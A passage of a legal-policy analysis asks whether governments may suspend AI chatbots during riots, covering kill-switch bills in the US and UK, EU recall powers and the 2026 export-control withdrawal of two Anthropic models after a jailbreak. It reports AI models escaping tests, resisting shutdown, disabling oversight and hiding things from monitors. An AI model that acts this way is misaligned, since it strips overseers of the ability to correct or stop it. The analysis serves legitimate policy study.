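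The Committee's rule for newspapers suggests a more workable reading. A state may ban a publication only if it contains specific content that the state can legitimately prohibit and that cannot be separated from the rest. The same reasoning would allow a state to block a whole online service only when nobody can separate the harmful content from everything else. The second French condition is similar, but it depends on whether someone can do so immediately. Separation is often possible. After a streamer died on the video platform Kick, a French court refused to block the whole site and ordered targeted measures, according to a headline in the European Audiovisual Observatory's *IRIS 2026-1* (2026).

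Separation is harder to define for a chatbot. A TikTok video exists before the government objects to it, so officials can identify it and ask the company to remove it. A chatbot composes each answer on request and may word it differently next time, so there is no stored answer to remove. A search engine also responds to requests, but it points to existing pages, and an order can name the ones to leave out. An order about a chatbot would have to describe a kind of answer in advance, such as instructions for making petrol bombs.

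The provider could then refuse those requests and answer the rest, which makes the harmful content severable. It would misjudge some borderline requests, because a shopkeeper asking how petrol bombs spread fire uses much the same words as a rioter. Users would also need to know about the order, since otherwise they could not tell whether the state had required a refusal or the company had chosen it.

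"Content-specific" is better read as covering only orders against answers that the state could lawfully prohibit if a person had written them. Petrol bomb instructions would probably qualify, but an explanation of why people are rioting would not. If describing a kind of answer were enough, an order to refuse every question about the riots would count as content-specific, even though it would suppress the political debate that the Committee protects most strongly.

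### The French conditions applied to one chatbot

Suppose the interior minister orders internet companies to block the chatbot "until things calm down", and a court applies the French conditions. The minister must first show that the circumstances are exceptional. In New Caledonia, people had died, roads were impassable and prisoners had mutinied. Three nights of riots in several cities might not be enough if the police, courts and hospitals are still working.

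If the riots are serious enough, the minister must show that the block is essential. The French court relied on how quickly TikTok's algorithms spread inciting videos to large audiences. A chatbot answers one person, and the answer reaches a crowd only if that person posts it elsewhere. The minister would need different evidence, for example that rioters had repeatedly used this chatbot's instructions to make weapons. Even then, rioters could switch to a rival chatbot or an open-weight model, which makes it harder to call the block essential. Blocking every chatbot would partly solve that problem but would restrict much more expression.

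The second condition is probably the hardest to meet. The provider can already refuse particular kinds of user request, so the minister would have to ask for that before ordering a block. A block becomes easier to defend if the provider ignores the minister, or if it tries to comply and the dangerous answers continue.

An order blocking the chatbot "until things calm down" would fail the third condition, as Attal's decision did. An order would have a better chance if it blocked the chatbot for, say, 48 hours while the provider added the necessary refusals, and ended sooner if they worked. The government could not keep the block in place just because the riots went on for another week.

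A French court might therefore uphold a short block of an uncooperative provider. The block could still be challenged as a generic ban under paragraph 43, and under the ECOWAS Court's reasoning it would be unlawful unless a statute authorised it. Users might also have to wait a long time for a ruling, because a judge who followed the 2024 order could refuse urgent relief on the ground that other chatbots were still available.

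## What powers to suspend AI systems exist or have been proposed?

In most countries, an interior minister would need a statute to suspend an AI service. Politicians in Washington, London and Brussels have recently proposed or passed powers to stop AI systems, but mostly for systems that escape control or help someone attack a power grid. Riots alone would not trigger any of these powers. Older emergency telecommunications laws do cover public disorder, but most apply to whole networks and give a government no obvious way to suspend a single chatbot.

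### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system, or a product incorporating one, to others through an API or hosted service that the company runs, if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company behind a very successful app built on someone else's model could therefore qualify, but a small group running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model would not. The department would update both definitions every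 year, so coverage could change without a vote in Congress.

The Secretary could give an order only after a "covered incident". The incident must happen outside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave under controlled conditions, and outside other structured tests. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
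3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and disobeying instructions where critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context" is involved.

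Under subsection (c), the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred", so even strong evidence of an imminent incident is not enough. Some supporters describe the bill more broadly, including Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said it would empower the government to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill does mention credible risk, but in a passage about graduated controls that the department should consider requiring companies to build.

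After an incident, the Secretary may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", up to stopping inference for every user. This test is less demanding than Article 19(3)'s because the bill does not mention the lawful expression that users would lose or require the Secretary to choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The Secretary could conclude that a grave incident justifies cutting off everyone, even if suspending a hundred accounts would have been enough. The bill also sets no time limit on an order, although the company could ask for reconsideration and go to court.

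Refusing would be expensive. The general penalty is up to $2 million a day, but it rises to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. At that rate, a company that only just meets the revenue threshold would lose a year's revenue from the system in 25 days.

The list of incidents does not include riots, but a government might still try to fit them in. Suppose the provider trained its chatbot to refuse requests for petrol bomb instructions, rioters found wording that got round the refusals, and the fires killed ten people. Officials could claim that unintended conduct caused the deaths, because the developer did not intend the chatbot to give those answers. But the arsonists chose to act on what they read, so it would be a stretch to say that the system caused the deaths. Officials could instead call a riot a "high-stakes context", but they would still have to show that the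 chatbot was pursuing an unintended goal, and a chatbot that a user has tricked is more naturally described as doing what the user wants.

Concealment would be an easier pretext, because the bill sets no minimum harm for it. A government that wanted the model off during the riots could cite a single past occasion when it hid something from a monitor. But the order would have to be proportionate to the concealment, however bad the riots were, and a nationwide shutdown probably would not be.

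The bill may not cover the two cases that its sponsors used to justify it. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office cited an OpenAI model that escaped a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. Lieu's office also cited the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models, which it attributed to their advanced hacking capabilities, but having a dangerous capability is not one of the four incidents.

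In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post on 18 November. Broadband Breakfast reports that he wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Britain's "last-resort" clause

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a shutdown power as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services from cyberattack. The campaign group ControlAI, which published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, worked with Sobel on the proposal, and MPs from several parties sponsored it.

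The text, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would allow regulations that empower the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

- The security or operation of one or more relevant network and information systems has suffered a compromise.
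- The use or operation of an AI system caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise poses a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is looser than the American one. The compromise must already exist, but the catastrophe need only be reasonably likely. The system can be any size, as long as it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. Most importantly for riots, the definition includes compromises caused by "non-autonomous means", so it covers people who misuse a system that is working normally.

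The minister might be able to use NC12 if rioters used a chatbot to write code that disabled an ambulance dispatch system, but not if they used it to word a call to gather outside a police station, because that would not compromise a network. If a dispatch system crashed for unknown reasons on the third night of rioting, the case would be harder. The system may have failed under the volume of emergency calls, but the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system contributed.

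NC12 also has a practical limit, because a British minister can close data centres only in Britain. A chatbot that runs on chips in Virginia would stay available. Closing a data centre would also stop everything else that runs there, including services unrelated to AI.

Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026. The bill went to the House of Lords the next day. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that peers called for a kill switch in early September as a "vital safety net". The government seemed undecided at first. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

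A week later the Cabinet Office rejected the kill switch, saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (quoted in Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere" (extract in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

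That objection is good if the danger is a system built and run abroad, but weaker if the danger is local, such as an AI agent malfunctioning in a British hospital. It hardly applies to riots, because the minister would mainly want to stop people in British cities from using the chatbot that week.

The government then introduced its own AI clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment of 19 October is about learning how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. Smith's opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), describes it as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith adds that if an energy company uses a model, the developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical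 supplier. Part 4 of the bill lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations in the interests of national security. If those directions can reach AI developers, the government may gain some of the power of the kill switch it refused, without NC12's definition of an emergency.

None of this is law yet. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

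### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, such as those that run chatbots. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request, "where necessary and appropriate", that a provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to start on 2 August 2026.

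The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The wording on restriction and recall does not repeat this condition. Read literally, it would let the Commission seek a recall just because a provider had failed to complete its paperwork, although the phrase "necessary and appropriate" and the general EU principle of proportionality should prevent that.

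Article 93 is closer to the law on unsafe products than to an emergency power. Unrest does not trigger it but could be relevant, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on public security and on society as a whole. A model that helped to spread violence across several member states might qualify, though one linked only to three nights of riots in one country probably would not. The power belongs to the Commission, so an interior minister could only ask the Commission to use it, and the riots would probably end before anyone had finished evaluating the model.

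### Older powers that do cover unrest

Governments have had emergency powers over communications for much longer, and some of them clearly apply during riots.

| Law | When the government may use it | What it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| US Communications Act 1934, section 706(c) | The president proclaims war, a threat of war, "public peril", disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations, probably including mobile phone masts |
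| The same Act, section 706(d) | The president proclaims war or a threat of war | Facilities for communication by wire, arguably including internet cables |
| UK Communications Act 2003, section 132 | The Secretary of State reasonably believes it necessary to protect public safety or health, or for national security | A company's entitlement to provide a communications network or service |
| India's Telecommunications Act 2023, section 20, and its 2024 suspension rules | A public emergency or a public safety need, including to keep public order | Telecom services, for up to 15 days per order |
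| India's Information Technology Act 2000, section 69A | The interests of public order, national security and certain other aims | Public access to information on any computer |

An American president could plausibly call nationwide riots a "public peril" under section 706(c). The section also requires the measure to be necessary for national security or defence, but lets the president decide whether it is. The president could therefore use it to shut off mobile phones across a city, but it would not obviously cover a chatbot, which reaches many users by cable. Suspending cable services would require section 706(d), which applies only during a war or threat of war, not during domestic riots.

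The British power is easier to apply to unrest, because riots threaten public safety. But it covers companies that provide communications networks and services, which mainly means carrying signals, and an AI provider relies on other companies to carry its answers. The minister could act against those companies, and might argue that section 132 permits an order to block one chatbot because it allows an entitlement to be "restricted" as well as suspended. That reading would extend a power over who may run a network to cover what people may reach on it.

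A more likely route in Britain is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, such as loss of life or damage to property. Severe riots could meet that definition. The regulations must be proportionate to the emergency and lapse after 30 days. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, so a court could still test a chatbot ban against the right to free expression.

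India's laws best suit the minister's purpose. The 2024 rules, which replaced the 2017 rules that the Supreme Court considered in the Kashmir case, apply to telecom services. Section 69A applies to information "generated, transmitted, received, stored or hosted" on any computer, which plainly covers a chatbot's answers. The government used it in June 2020 to block TikTok and 58 other apps with links to China. Both Indian statutes let officials act when it is "necessary or expedient". Expediency is a much lower standard than the necessity that Article 19(3) requires, so an order could be valid in India and still breach the ICCPR.

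In countries without a law like section 69A, a minister who wants to suspend one chatbot may have clear power only to disconnect a whole network. That would be easier to base on a statute than suspending the chatbot alone, but much harder to justify as proportionate.

### The case for a shutdown power

The practical argument is that companies have to build a shutdown mechanism before an emergency, particularly since a system might resist being shut down. A statement from Ted Lieu's office says that no current rule requires developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. It also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who says that in controlled tests advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down.

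Governments also improvise when they lack a suitable law. The sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June 2026, and France relied on a doctrine from the First World War to block TikTok. Under Article 19(3), this improvisation is the best reason to legislate. A statute passed in calm conditions can let people know in advance what may trigger a shutdown, who decides and how long it may last, and judges can hold the government to it.

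Sobel argues from the scale of the possible harm. ControlAI quotes him as telling *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike". If that is even slightly likely, the drawbacks of having an unused legal power are small by comparison.

Other arguments are less persuasive. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares kill switches to brakes, which let cars go fast, and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win more customers. That might be a reason for companies to build a switch, but it does not explain why a minister should control it. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. But voters may want companies to be able to stop a rogue system without wanting the government to switch off a chatbot during a protest.

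None of these arguments involves unrest. They support a power to suspend an AI system based on what the system does, so a government that wanted to suspend one because of riots would have to make a separate case.

### Vague triggers, misuse and the switch itself

Some triggers are worded vaguely. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Secretary act when a system conceals an "intention", but AI researchers disagree about whether models have intentions and how to detect them. NC12 refers to "significant degradation" of national security without saying how much is significant. Some vagueness is unavoidable because nobody can list every way a new technology might fail. But a user could not foresee losing a service over a finding about its hidden intentions, so the House bill's trigger might fail the legality condition.

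Political misuse is a more serious worry during unrest, when a government has the most to gain from silencing people. Here, the US bill's order power deserves less attention than its requirement that companies be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law" or of the service's own terms. A formal order to do so would still require a covered incident. But once officials have a recognised role in identifying suspicious patterns of use, they may start making informal requests. During riots, for example, they might ask a company to suspend users who ask where people are gathering. A company that depends on the same department's goodwill might comply, leaving its users with no order to challenge.

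In the bill's defence, providers can already suspend accounts, and governments can already ask them to. The bill would also make the Secretary report each order to Congress, which is more open than an informal request. It might therefore reduce secret pressure if companies insisted on formal orders, but it doesn't require them to do so.

The shutdown system proposed in NC12 could itself become a danger. NC12 would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, set up secure channels to the Secretary of State and rehearse. Anyone who broke into that system could try to turn off AI tools that hospitals and emergency services rely on, and a riot would be an effective time to do it. In the debate on NC12, MPs were already worried about this kind of vulnerability in other technologies. According to Hansard, the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy described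 how Norway and Denmark realised that hundreds of buses imported from China contained kill switches that someone could have used to disable their public transport. The comparison is imperfect, since a foreign manufacturer had access to the buses and the British government would control its own switch, but an attacker who found a way in could exploit either system.

A legitimate shutdown could also cause harm if essential services depend on the model. The US bill directs the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but does not repeat that instruction in the subsection on emergency orders.

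Britain has a further problem because most of the models its people use are foreign. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that British firms would still rely on foreign technology. New powers might also make foreign companies slower to offer their models in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI in which companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures do not show how much delay a shutdown power would add. Another government may also be better able to shut these models down. If the US government ordered an American provider to stop inference, people in Britain could lose access to its chatbot during a riot for unrelated reasons, and NC12 would not give a British minister the power to restore it.

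## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two models made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot, and Anthropic withdrew both from every customer that evening. The US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The case involved no unrest, but it is a real suspension whose legal basis, resulting lawsuit and effects on users can be assessed against the three-part test.

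### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

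Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about another matter. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

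Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm the next day, a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. HSF Kramer, a law firm, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

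Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed up, the latest of them being Claude Opus 4.8 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Competitors' models were unaffected.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier and promised government testers more access to future models before release.

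### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had shown a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the government issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

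Anthropic described a much smaller problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

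The two sides also disagree about who refused to cooperate. According to CEPA, a policy institute, Anthropic says officials gave it an ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely sought its help. A Lawfare article supports the government on this point, arguing that the company dismissed a concern it should have taken seriously.

The government did not publish its evidence, so the most detailed account of the flaw comes from a company with an interest in playing it down. Still, the accounts are at least partly compatible. The flaw the researchers demonstrated may have been minor, and officials may have feared what the next jailbreak would expose.

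### Is using a model from abroad an "export"?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but no earlier letter had been as broad.

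He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for invoking the regulation, but calls its use against every foreign person in the world unprecedented.

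A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. The regulations also treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but this still requires a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 likewise treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

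The government could make two arguments in reply. First, Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers arguably count as "technology," which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Second, access may gradually give away the technology itself, because foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of another model's answers, a practice known as distillation. In response to the second argument, Harvard Law Review argues that people can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. The first argument is better, but it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the entire model, including its help with contracts and homework.

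No court resolved the dispute over the order. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that builds drafting tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. Legion argued that no statute authorised the order and that the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for a step of this importance. It also argued that the models' answers were "informational materials", which raises the question of whether access to a model is speech. It asked the court to strike down the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

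Legion dropped the case after the models came back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated rather than sue over the order, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find this faster than litigation. That may be good advice for a company, but it leaves users without a ruling that would protect them in a future suspension.

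### Legality: a private letter

Article 19 is not directly enforceable in American courts, and nobody asked an international body to examine the directive. Applying the test here is therefore an analytical exercise, and it assumes that using a model counts as protected expression. The analysis does not depend on what obligations the United States has to people abroad, because millions of people inside the country could lose access too.

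Users could hardly have foreseen the order. Published opinions available in early June stated that remote access was not an export. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licensing requirement in a letter that users could not read until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The best defence is that the statute and the regulations are public, and one of the regulations Lutnick cited allows the department to notify companies individually. Anthropic, which had to carry out the order, received it in writing. National security laws also have to be fairly general, because nobody can list every future threat. France's Conseil d'État accepted a much vaguer basis for the TikTok block in New Caledonia.

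But the order restricted users as well as Anthropic, and the department's published position had suggested the opposite. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and none was required (S&P Global, 2026). If Kessler is right, the order may have been valid in American law, but the Act then lets one department restrict a service used by millions without consulting anyone. That is close to the "unfettered discretion" that the UN Human Rights Committee rejects. The directive probably fails the legality condition.

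### Legitimate aim: security or retaliation

Article 19(3) lists national security as a ground for restricting expression, and the government's concern had some basis. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Some commentators thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was.

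The suspicion of another motive comes from an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon later labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, according to the blogger Reece (2026).

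Courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's label. In August a federal judge in California found that the label was retaliation for public criticism, not a response to a credible threat, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. Neither case was about the June directive, which came from a different department.

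Two facts support the government. First, it lifted the controls within three weeks, which would be odd if it had wanted to punish Anthropic. Second, on the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Officials were evidently worried about more than one company, although they made a request to OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties.

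A court would probably accept national security as the aim, but it should still ask for evidence of the specific threat, which Lutnick's letter did not provide.

### Necessity: an order wider than the flaw

If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday evening could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 a few minutes later. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5 or other comparable models, and Rozenshtein reports that it had no plans to do so. Kimi K2.7 was also available. A ban does little to protect anyone when attackers can switch to another model so easily.

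The government could answer that these models matched only what the researchers had got out of Fable 5, not what Mythos 5 could do. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, so a small flaw in those safeguards could be more worrying than the same flaw in a weaker product. Officials who heard about the jailbreak on Thursday could not be sure by Friday that nobody would find a worse one. This is a reasonable case for acting quickly against Fable 5, but a poor one for withdrawing Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had the model with fewer safeguards and gained nothing from a jailbreak of Fable 5.

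Several narrower orders were possible. Lutnick could have required Anthropic to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report, or limited the ban to the countries named in the regulation he cited. He could also have exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the start, as he did two weeks later. Rozenshtein warned that excluding those staff might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A fix was possible, since Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests, but this harms users much less than losing the model.

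In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes matching the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring, and more serious risks would lead to restricted access. Only an acute threat would justify an emergency order, which would lapse unless an independent check confirmed the danger.

Sacks's account is the government's best answer. If Amodei really refused to fix the flaw, officials had tried a milder measure and it had failed. The government can also say that it never ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says officials knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone. Officials knew the effect by Saturday morning at the latest, and they kept the ban on Fable 5 for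 another 17 days.

The conditions for ending the order were also unclear. Sacks said a fix would end it, but Transformer quotes an Axios report in which an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic could write a patch, but it had no control over those systems. An order that lasts "until further notice" is indefinite, which was also a defect of the TikTok block that the Conseil d'État annulled.

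The order Lutnick issued probably fails the necessity requirement, even if officials were right to be alarmed. A short order against Fable 5 alone, with stated reasons and an end date, might have passed.

### What users and defenders lost

Anthropic says it had deployed the withdrawn model to "hundreds of millions of people", but the evidence of what they lost is mostly individual accounts. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not recover ground lost to competitors. A company seeking an injunction has to argue something like this, and Legion was still in business when it dropped its case.

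Security teams may have suffered more. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had held back American allies' cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, lost access to the models while evaluating them. According to CEPA, Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to assess the research behind the order, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. None of this shows that an attack succeeded because a defender lacked Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

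Most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, so they lost far less than people do in a network shutdown. But if those other models could also do what alarmed the government, the order achieved less. If Fable 5 was uniquely capable, the government had more reason to act, but lawful users lost something they could not replace.

### What the episode means for a suspension during riots

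Nobody accused Fable 5's users of organising violence or spreading false reports in June, so the episode provides no evidence about whether suspending a chatbot calms a riot. An interior minister could not use it as a legal model either, because the provisions Lutnick cited concern foreign access and national security, and a government facing riots would mainly want to restrict domestic users.

The episode is evidence that a limited order can affect people it doesn't target. Lutnick's order named foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A provider ordered to cut off "rioters" would also struggle to identify them, and might suspend the service for everyone. Since the order, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. Better information about users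 would allow narrower suspensions, but during unrest it would also help a government find out what each user had asked.

Anthropic switched off the models within hours, without any judge's approval. Legion sued 11 days later, and the government lifted the controls a week after that, before any ruling on whether they were lawful. The same timing would be worse for users during riots, because most riots would be over by the time the controls were lifted.

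Anthropic's quick compliance is also a poor guide to how a provider would respond to a foreign government's order, because the company faced criminal penalties at home.

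## Does freedom of expression protect access to an AI service?

Article 19(3) applies only to restrictions on the freedom in Article 19(2) to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. If using a chatbot falls outside that freedom, the interior minister can switch it off without meeting the three-part test, and only other rights and national law protect users. According to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), people still debate whether expression produced with AI deserves the same protection as other human expression, and the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI.

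### The users' rights are enough

Article 19(2) protects both receiving and imparting information, in any medium. During a riot, someone who asks a chatbot which streets are safe or has it translate a police announcement is receiving information, and someone who asks it to shorten a statement for a residents' website is preparing to impart it. In *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, Anzabi (2026) argues that the article's wording is a solid basis for protecting what AI generates. She adds that seeking information became the leading use of generative AI in 2025 across six countries, including France, Japan and the United States.

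The case for protecting access to an AI service rests on the rights of the people who use it, because a chatbot has no right to speak. The *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, October 2025), written by the free-expression experts of the UN and three regional organisations, states that "human rights cannot be claimed by artificial intelligence".

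A lawyer for the government might reply that the right to receive information requires a sender, and that a chatbot's answer has none because nobody wrote it. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights described this right as stopping governments from blocking information that others are willing to impart. The best candidate for the sender is the provider, which built the service, set its rules and chose to offer its answers to anyone who asks. The provider doesn't know what each answer will be, but the same is true of a company that runs a search engine.

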